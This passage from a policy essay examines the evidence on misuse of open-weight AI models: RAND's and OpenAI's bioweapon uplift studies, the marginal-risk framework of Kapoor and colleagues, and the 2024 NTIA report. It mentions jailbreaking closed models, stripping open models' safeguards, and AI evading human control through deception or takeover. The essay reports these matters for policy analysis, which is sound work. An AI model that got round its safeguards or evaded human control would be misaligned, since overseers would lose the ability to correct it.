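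This is a good argument that uplift will grow, because much of the knowledge used in medical research also applies to weapons. It does not show how large the uplift will be, or how much of it depends on publishing the weights. 1a3orn doubted that a tutor willing to discuss plague would help much more than one who taught biotechnology in general, and thought that people unable to disguise their questions probably couldn't make a weapon anyway. If most of the help is ordinary biology teaching, a closed model will give it too. The co-author thought safeguards and customer identity checks could still address a significant part of the risk from closed models. Neither had measurements of how much dangerous help a closed model would withhold.

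Of the 2023 warnings, this is the clearest case of one narrowed by someone who had helped make it. The critics had shown that the hackathon could not establish how much Llama 2 added, and a co-author agreed, though this did not mean the model was useless to a terrorist. That left a forecast about better models, supported by an argument about what an expert tutor can do. The co-author hoped that more rigorous studies "from RAND and others" would help to settle the matter.

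### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran the exercise for RAND, a US research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They wrote four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and gave each to three teams of three people. One team in each scenario had only the internet. The other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". RAND did not name the models, saying only that both were available in summer 2023. Each team spent seven weeks writing a plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

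Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 for unworkable to 9 for flawless. Because an attack has to work in both respects, RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, less than the 3 given to a plan with two 3s.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
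|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such studies. None of the plans reached the 7 required to count as satisfactory.

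RAND's published scores imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better. At least for teams like these, that rules out a model that turns a typical plan into a satisfactory one, but not an improvement of half a point.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0. That is a little optimistic, because a study of this size would miss a true difference of 1.0 about half the time. They estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams, but judging by their scores, it would take closer to sixteen times as many.

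Scores varied so much because the teams differed. The internet-only team in scenario 4, for example, used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise. RAND also added three teams to scenario 3, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. RAND attributed this score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. Fewer experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

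The two inexperienced teams were RAND's closest match to the people Amodei and Gopal's team worried about most. RAND had no inexperienced team with only the internet to compare them with, so their low scores do not show whether the models helped.

RAND's main finding was that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could usefully assist with. The scores alone don't establish that, but RAND also relied on the chat logs, in which the researchers found alarming answers but none that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The exercise covered only planning, so Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND may have overstated its results in concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack.

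RAND tested only models with their safeguards in place, which is the study's most important limitation for the debate about open weights. LLM A refused so many questions that one team "defaulted to using Google instead", so its result may partly reflect how strong its safeguards were. LLM B refused less often, but its teams scored even lower, which is some evidence that refusals don't fully explain the results.

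### OpenAI's test of experts and students

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study with individual participants and shorter tasks. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, with 25 people in each of the four conditions. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version.

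Participants had up to five hours in a supervised session to do five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. They judged accuracy by whether an answer included the key steps, and a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that these might just reflect how much text a model produces. People with GPT-4 did not work faster. Gopal and colleagues had argued that "ease and apparent feasibility" would encourage more people to try, but in this study people with GPT-4 did not rate the tasks as significantly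 easier.

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences and described the effect on accuracy as "at most a mild uplift". The lack of significance depended on a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a few that look significant by chance, so the correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

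The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this was the wrong analysis. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many results without a clear hypothesis, whereas the purpose of this study was to find out whether a model makes people more accurate. OpenAI's researchers themselves pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but in safety testing, missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm.

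Marcus was right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test, and the experts' result is better read as weak evidence of uplift than as evidence of none. Some of his other arguments were less convincing. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on all of them.

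Marcus also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six. His recommendation of a larger study of experts, with a single test chosen in advance, was better supported.

OpenAI said a study of this size could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, even a single uncorrected test has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). With a significance threshold of 0.1%, the difference would have to be more than one standard deviation. Neither OpenAI nor RAND decided in advance what uplift would be too small to matter, so neither could conclude that a model was equivalent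 to the internet. OpenAI also said it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

### Open and closed models remained uncompared

Both studies included the control group that critics had asked for and used it to compare a language model with the internet. This comparison tests uplift, but testing the release claim would require comparing people who use a closed model with its safeguards to people who use an open-weight model without them.

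OpenAI came close to testing whether refusals matter, because it used GPT-4 both with and without them. The group with the unrestricted version improved more, but OpenAI gave that version only to experts and the standard version only to students, so the difference could equally be due to expertise. A keyword search found refusals in only about 10% of the students' conversations, although some students spent considerable time trying to get around them.

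The results therefore had limited bearing on the warnings about open weights. They made it less likely that the models of 2023 gave a large advantage to people who already had internet access, but a smaller advantage remained possible, especially for experts. Marcus wrote that "at present, we do not know" whether open models without safeguards would be more useful to bad actors than commercial models with them.

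## February 2024: the paper that made marginal risk the test

Critics of the hackathon paper wanted a comparison with the internet for biological weapons. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked for such a comparison for every kind of misuse attributed to open models, first in a policy brief in December 2023 and then in a longer paper in February 2024. In the longer paper, they set out what a study must contain to establish a marginal risk, and found that six of seven earlier studies fell short.

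### From a workshop to a policy brief

The idea was circulating before Gopal and colleagues published their experiment. In September 2023 the two universities held a workshop on open models, which Klyman (2023) summarised in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said people should ask whether regulation was necessary "given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual", meaning what would happen without them. Ho added that the sharper question was whether open models needed any rules of their own. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who had helped develop the attack strings that work on both open and closed models, said nobody could guarantee that closed models were more secure.

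Ho and nine others developed the question into a brief for policymakers, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023). They named two baselines, closed models and existing technologies such as search engines, and went through the alleged risks one at a time. They thought getting people to see disinformation was a bigger obstacle for propagandists than the cost of writing it. Phishing emails do their damage mainly through the malware that comes with them, which email filters and browsers can block regardless of who wrote the text. They could not tell whether voice-cloning scams worked better than ordinary scams, but they noted that the developer of a closed model can ask for a credit card and trace a recording to the user who made it.

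Sexual images, the best-documented harm from open models, were the exception. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that open image generators seemed to pose "unique risks" because they made it much easier to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child abuse. They also pointed out that proposals to license models that take a great deal of computing power to train would not have covered these image generators, which take far less.

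### Twenty-five authors

Nine of the brief's ten authors and 16 other people wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and released it on 27 February 2024. The NTIA had opened a public consultation on open models the week before.

The 25 authors came from 16 organisations, and 13 of them worked mainly at universities. Four worked at companies with a stake in openness: Joelle Pineau at Meta; Yacine Jernite at Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Peter Cihon at GitHub, which hosts open-source code; and Victor Storchan at Mozilla's AI company. Most of the others worked at non-profit groups, including EleutherAI, which publishes open models, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

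Nine of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, which acknowledged that people can abuse open models but concluded that for safety and security "openness is an antidote, not a poison". None of the 25 had co-written Seger and colleagues' paper or the hackathon paper, and none worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Bengio, Russell and Amodei were not among them. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Kolter gave feedback on a draft of the paper, which does not imply that they agreed with it.

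Agreement among these 25 people is poor evidence of an academic consensus, but who they are does not make their analysis wrong, because they gave reasons that anyone can check. They did not claim a consensus, and they called their work a position paper and wrote of "widespread disagreement" about the subject. A few months later, four of them helped write *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which cited Seger and colleagues for one side of the debate and the December brief for the other.

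A broader agreement about the method formed that year. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, brought together a group that included Elizabeth Seger, Toner, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of the 25 authors. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported what the 18 signatories agreed on, including that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits. They did not settle on a baseline, but listed search engines as one of several possibilities.

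The signatories also wrote that they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They called this judgement "tentative at best" and thought that some future models, and perhaps a few existing ones, could be too risky to release openly without more caution. By mid-2024, people with very different views accepted that the risk of a release should be compared with a baseline, but they had not agreed on which baseline to use or how much additional risk was too much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

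### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, a method that security engineers use to work out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. An analysis of misuse should do six things:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how people would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government need separate analyses.
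2. Describe the existing risk without open models. For phishing, this would include how much damage emails written by people already do.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings in browsers, and laws.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. If the baseline is a closed model, this includes checking how well its safeguards work.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, whether by improving existing defences or building new ones, perhaps with the help of open models.
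6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The second and third steps establish the baseline, and the fourth measures how much risk a release adds to it. The fifth turns to the risk that remains after people have responded to the release, which may be much less than the initial increase. An email provider can update a filter quickly, but a legislature may take years to pass a law. Kapoor and colleagues gave no rule for counting the harm done in the meantime.

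Considering every step from model to victim also suggests other remedies. Someone worried about phishing could restrict language models, but could also improve the software that opens the emails.

### Seven studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step fully, partly or not at all. They used a study by Seger and colleagues for cyberattacks and one by Gopal and colleagues for biological weapons. The other five studies were by Hazell on phishing emails aimed at named individuals, Musser on disinformation, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos on altered intimate images, and Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material.

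| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
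| Lakatos | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Four of the seven gave no adequate evidence of marginal risk. The hackathon paper did worst, with four steps missing. Gopal and colleagues named the threat clearly and mentioned some obstacles, such as how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus. But Kapoor and colleagues noted that the paper made no comparison with the internet, and they found no evidence that the liability and insurance rules it proposed would work.

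Musser's study is useful but incomplete by this standard. Musser gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing whether propagandists want more text than they already have, whether that text persuades anybody, and what it costs to run the accounts that spread it.

Thiel and colleagues passed every step, which means that their analysis was complete, not that the harm is large. They estimated that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied, which gave them a baseline. They also showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, explained why open weights made watermarks easy to disable, and described how large numbers of these images would burden the moderators and police who look for real children.

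Kapoor and colleagues cautioned, both beside the ratings in the main text and in the appendix, that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed. It means only that the studies "on their own" do not show an increased marginal risk. They did not require the studies they included to compare open models with anything, so some were rated poorly on a question they were not designed to answer. And because they chose one study for each kind of misuse, "six of seven" cannot be read as an estimate for the whole literature.

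The ratings also involve judgement. Hazell got "none" for existing defences after a brief discussion with little analysis, while Ovadya and Whittlestone got "partial" for what seems much the same. A stricter or more generous reader would change several entries. The main finding depends less on judgement, because the studies that got "none" for marginal risk had mostly left out the comparison.

Kapoor and colleagues rated only Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks, and marked it down partly because it gave no evidence that open models had contributed to incidents by helping people write malware. But Seger and colleagues were warning about models "likely to be developed in the near future", which could not have caused any incidents yet. The lack of a comparison between open models and search engines or closed models is a fairer criticism.

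### Finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases to show what a full analysis would look like, and they called the results preliminary. One case was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

Attackers have always had an advantage here because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers have also had automated tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it fail. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one mistake does not expose everything.

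Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate this work. People advertised such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether any relied on open models, or whether closed models would have stopped an attacker. In a small demonstration, Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw. Both pointed out that the code copied data without checking that it would fit in the space available. A programmer checking their own work would ask the same question as a hacker, so a developer who monitors a closed model would have trouble telling the two apart.

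Google had used language models for defense, to extend a fuzzer's reach and to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders would benefit more than attackers because defenders have better access to the systems they protect. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

Calling the marginal risk "low" is a stronger conclusion than calling the evidence insufficient, because it is an estimate of the risk. Kapoor and colleagues did not accept a high marginal risk without evidence of incidents, yet here they treated the lack of known attacks as partial support for a low one. They had other reasons, mainly the experience with earlier tools. They also argued that closed models would help attackers too, which makes the difference between open and closed models small without making the total risk small.

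The paper stated the assumptions behind its verdict. Defenders would have to keep their better access to the most advanced tools, including those based on open models, and invest in using them. The balance between attack and defence would also have to stay roughly the same as models improved. The verdict therefore applied to early 2024, and the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026 tested these assumptions.

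The low rating also applied only to vulnerability detection. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that malware needs a separate analysis and complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. Malware was the main cyber threat in Seger and colleagues' paper, so the rating does not address their warning.

### Altered intimate images

The other case was the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Individuals or online groups usually make these pictures, and their victims include public figures and people they know.

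This harm existed long before open foundation models. People had caused it with Photoshop and later with face-swapping programs. A Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Some defences also existed, such as a non-profit service that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

Even against that baseline, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added a considerable risk. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, people with no special skill can use it with much less effort than editing a photograph takes. Developers of closed image generators can enforce limits on these pictures, but users of open ones can easily get around such limits. Over the previous two years, people had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and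 several incidents had identifiable victims.

Defence looked difficult. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or an iPhone, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. New laws might have little effect on people who share images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

This result shows that the test can confirm a warning. If it always found that people could do the same harm with older tools, it would be a way of dismissing concerns. Kapoor and colleagues found a large marginal risk even though an older tool existed, because the new one was easier to use and many more people were using it.

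They recommended action against models tailored to make such pictures, and against the sites and accounts that distribute them, because stopping the spread of the general models was no longer feasible. They did not conclude that developers should stop publishing image generators. Their policy is reasonable for models already in circulation. But restriction had become futile because developers had already published those models, so the same reasoning is a weaker argument for releasing a new model that makes such pictures better.

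### What the paper claimed about biology

A lack of evidence that open models add risk is easy to confuse with evidence that they add no risk. The first only describes the state of research, so a government might respond by paying for better studies. With evidence of no added risk, it could turn to other problems.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models, and they named biological weapons as an example. They did not claim that the models were safe. The December brief by Bommasani and colleagues likewise said that the limited evidence "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk". The July 2024 conference version, *Position* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 as its example of an open model and kept the finding about research unchanged. The finding could still apply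 because it was about gaps in studies, whereas a finding that Llama 2 was safe would have needed new tests for Llama 3.

Elsewhere the paper came closer to the second claim. According to a footnote, the RAND and OpenAI trials found that language models do "not significantly increase" access to dangerous information compared with the internet. A reader could easily take this to mean "not by much", but neither trial was large enough to show that.

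In the announcement of the paper, four of its authors called the hackathon study "a cautionary tale" and said the results of the two trials stood in "stark contrast" to its claims. But the hackathon study's main claim was about future models, and the four also warned that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggested, as 1a3orn had, that access to information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that defences aimed at later steps might therefore work better.

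The paper was less consistent about information that people could already find. Its example of a model merely duplicating an existing risk was providing biological facts that are also on Wikipedia. With images, it had considered how much easier the new tool made the job, not just whether Photoshop existed. Gopal and colleagues had similarly argued that models save effort in biology even when the facts are public. There was plenty of evidence of people using image generators to cause harm, and none of people using language models to make pathogens. That justifies a different verdict on the evidence, but the presence of the facts on Wikipedia does not show how much a model adds.

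### What the framework leaves out

The framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It can show that several parties, such as model developers and social media platforms, need to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

The marginal risk test also covers only risks that people have already identified, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged. This favours open release, because the test does not count a developer's ability to withdraw a closed model when an unforeseen danger appears.

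The framework covers intentional misuse by people. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems themselves escape human control. Bateman and colleagues listed loss of control among the warnings people had made about open models, and a low marginal risk of phishing or hacking does not address the concerns of people who worry mainly about it. Much of the 2023 case for restriction had been about the future, but Stefano Maffulli, one of the 25 authors, regarded the framework's focus on the present as a strength. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, he hoped for a debate based on "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios".

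Where evidence was insufficient, Kapoor and colleagues expected the people who wanted restrictions to supply most of it. They advised policymakers to consider further measures if research showed marginal risks large enough to warrant concern, and to impose heavy burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. They singled out liability for how other people use a model, which Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, because open developers can hardly monitor or prevent that use. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a newsletter post about the December brief, had gone further and said such liability would amount to a "de facto ban".

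This allocation of the burden does not follow from the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues conceded that how large the economic benefits of open models were was also "largely undocumented", so they were recommending a default without good measurements of either the risks or the benefits. Bateman and colleagues asked more of developers. For the most advanced models, they recommended "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages, so that people could learn more about its marginal risks and benefits before its weights were public.

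## July 2024: the NTIA report turns the comparison into government advice

The experts whose views Bateman and colleagues reported had agreed to judge a release against a baseline, but had not chosen one. In July 2024 the NTIA, the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, chose three. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology and from weights already published. It advised the president not to restrict open weights for the time being, and to set up a way to tell when that advice was out of date.

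### From an executive order to a report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, the same month Gopal and colleagues published their experiment. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

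The order told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models of this kind whose weights are widely available. The NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 30 July and is based largely on what commenters and experts told the agency.

The definition has a size test and a danger test, but in practice the NTIA relied mainly on size. It excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from its scope, and it called Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, a dual-use foundation model without showing that it could do any of the dangerous things in the order. The size limit excluded the open image generators that people use to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. The agency listed this among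 the weaknesses of a restriction based on the definition. It also noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released after Biden signed the order, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

The agency addressed the third danger in the order, loss of human control, only in a footnote. It wrote that the AI agents of 2024 could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently, and that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

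### Who asked for a marginal-risk test

The NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that it should analyse marginal risks and benefits. To support this, it quoted 17 comments, about one in twenty of those it received. Several came from companies that publish, host or build on open models, including Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks. Others came from civil society groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology. One came from Bommasani and colleagues, whose December brief had made the same request.

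Among the supporters, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing epidemics, had the least obvious interest in openness. It cited Kapoor and colleagues on the importance of the comparison, but called the risks from open models with biological abilities "grave enough" that the government should prepare export controls now, in case it needed them later. It also pointed out that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on material such as virology papers would add to weapons development.

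So organizations with different positions used the same phrase. Databricks thought that the benefits already outweighed the marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". GitHub thought the evidence did not justify restrictions. Johns Hopkins accepted the comparison as a method and thought the answer might change.

They also had different baselines in mind. Meta and Bommasani and colleagues named closed models and older technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology added smaller models that carry similar risks and would be harder to control. The agency's third baseline, weights already in circulation, is similar but not limited to small models.

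The NTIA's list of 17 commenters includes no opponents, so it gives little indication of how many of the other 315 disagreed. At least one comment that the agency quoted elsewhere implies a different test. Anthony Barrett proposed that developers release a model in stages and withhold its weights until they had "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". Under that standard, a model is judged by whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it could fail even if it added nothing to what people can already do, or pass even if it added a little.

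### Three conditions and the highest baseline

For a risk or benefit to count as marginal, the NTIA required all of the following:

1. It is greater with widely available weights than with the same kind of model kept closed.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models that fall outside the definition.
3. It comes from models released in the future, over and above those whose weights are already widely available.

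Something that is greater than each of three numbers is greater than the largest of them. The NTIA gave no formula, but its conditions can be read as one:

marginal risk = risk with the release − max(risk from closed models, risk from other technology, risk from weights already published)

In the invented example, 10 people in 1,000 succeed at a harmful task with web search, 12 with a closed model and 13 with the new open model. If 11 would succeed with an older open model, the highest baseline is 12, so the release adds one success. Comparing the new model only with web search would give three. If the older open model were as good as the new one, the release would add none, no matter how few people succeeded with web search.

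This reading simplifies the report in two ways. The second condition, as worded, compares dual-use models in general with other technology, whereas the formula compares one release. The agency also said that the third condition matters most for policies that would restrict weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A government deciding whether to pay for better phishing filters could leave that condition out. In the example, leaving it out makes no difference, because closed models set the highest baseline either way.

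The conditions also apply to benefits. An open model lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, which no closed model does, so that benefit meets the first condition. If the hospital could already do this with an older open model, only the improvement counts. This makes the test less lopsided than if it discounted only harms.

The test is still hard to meet for anyone who wants restrictions. The second condition compares a large model with small ones too, so progress in small models and each new open release make it harder to justify restricting the next model.

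The agency said the comparison would help the government avoid imposing stricter rules on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Because the comparison addresses only whether to single out open models, the agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. Short accounts of the report tend to omit this warning. The agency wanted the government to manage the risks from both open and closed models, by different means if necessary.

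### Weapons: unclear, or none?

The NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might help people who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More people could get help from an open model, including those who can't jailbreak a closed one, and anyone could share a modified version without the developer knowing. The agency wrote that it "remains unclear" how much more such people would learn from an open model than from a closed model or a search engine.

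Two paragraphs later, the report was much more definite: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. The only note to that sentence cites no supporting study and mentions a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The closest evidence for the claim is RAND's planning exercise, which NTIA cited for nearby statements. The exercise covered only two models, so it cannot support a claim about every model. Neither it nor OpenAI's trial was large enough to rule out a modest uplift. In July 2024, it was accurate to say that nobody had demonstrated uplift. NTIA conceded a few lines later that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available open models.

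The evidence was also almost entirely about biology. The agency asked future researchers to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, but its own sentence about uplift covered all four.

The NTIA did not extend the finding to later models. It said that models trained on confidential or carefully selected data, or much better at multi-step reasoning, "may pose risks". It was more worried about biological design tools, programs for designing proteins or DNA sequences, than about chatbots, because such tools might produce information that no library has. Johns Hopkins had reported that within a month of the release of one such tool, an open model called Evo, somebody fine-tuned it on data about the shells of viruses that infect humans. With 7 billion parameters, Evo was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, though the agency thought it met most of the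 other requirements.

Like Kapoor and colleagues, the agency thought that information might not be the main obstacle to building a weapon, since someone still has to make the pathogen or chemical in a laboratory. Its sourcing for this claim was weak too. The printed report cites an article on the limits of AlphaFold's predictions, while the web version of the chapter, *Public Safety*, cites a RAND study in which teams only wrote plans. The claim is plausible, but neither source tested it.

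Nobody had measured the first condition, the difference between removing an open model's safeguards and jailbreaking a closed one. The agency named this as a subject for further research.

### Cyberattacks: uncertain, with some signs of use

The NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks "uncertain". Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection as low. The agency did not adopt that rating, but it borrowed some of their reasons, noting that free hacking tools such as Metasploit already exist and that attackers may not think it worth rebuilding their methods around a new model. It expected the risk to depend on the type of attack and the attacker's skill, and thought that open models might add most in the near term to phishing and other ways of tricking people.

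Here the agency could at least cite a reported case, in which the security company CrowdStrike had linked Llama 2 to an attempt to steal employees' login details. The agency was inconsistent about the strength of this evidence, writing in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" the attackers and in a note that it "has already helped" them. Even the stronger wording is a capability claim, which leaves open whether the attackers could have done the same with a closed model or with no model.

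The most useful evidence comparing open and closed models came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer. In its comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and a test of the models' abilities would miss this difference. But the case also shows that state-backed hackers were using closed models, so the baseline risk against which open models are compared is well above zero.

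The agency saw benefits for defenders as well, who can adapt an open model to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or leave them alone or promote them, and it recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show that restrictions were currently appropriate, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". Headlines about a government endorsement of open models matched the first half of that conclusion better than the second.

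Insufficient evidence alone does not justify either policy, so the agency needed other reasons to leave weights unrestricted. It argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question, that talent and investment might move to more permissive countries, and that developers abroad could publish similar weights anyway. Some commenters also thought that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. These are reasonable grounds for a default, but the argument about research is weaker for the most serious harms, because by the time a release revealed them, it would be too late to prevent them.

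The report proposed monitoring in three steps. First, the government would collect evidence by supporting research, testing models and, where appropriate, requiring audits, including audits of closed models. Second, it would keep a set of indicators for each risk, decide in advance what level of each should prompt a response, and compare the evidence with those thresholds. Third, if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, it could restrict access to certain models or control something else, such as laboratory materials.

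An appendix works through an example, the risk that models enable more people to build a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person needs in order to build it with the model's help, and the other is how easily that person can get the materials. The grid suggests responses for each combination:

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
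|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the grid, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means restricting certain classes of model, open and closed, 2 means restricting materials, and 3 means controlling who can fine-tune closed models on data such as biological sequences. The agency meant the grid to illustrate a procedure and did not propose these thresholds.

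Both indicators are absolute measures of who could build a weapon with a model, so they include people who could build it without one. If a chemist with a master's degree can already make some poison from unregulated supplies, restrictions would be warranted under the grid even if the model contributed nothing. The agency partly addressed this by telling evaluators to consider "the additional assistance that the model provides", but it did not build that comparison into the thresholds. Its worked example is therefore closer to the warnings of 2023 than to the three conditions earlier in the report.

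The plan also depended on staff and equipment that did not exist. The agency acknowledged that officials could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Evidence that arrives after the weights

The most serious difficulty is timing. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. The NTIA wrote that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights "might arise only after" somebody has released a model with those abilities, open or closed. If that model is open, a restriction would come too late to work.

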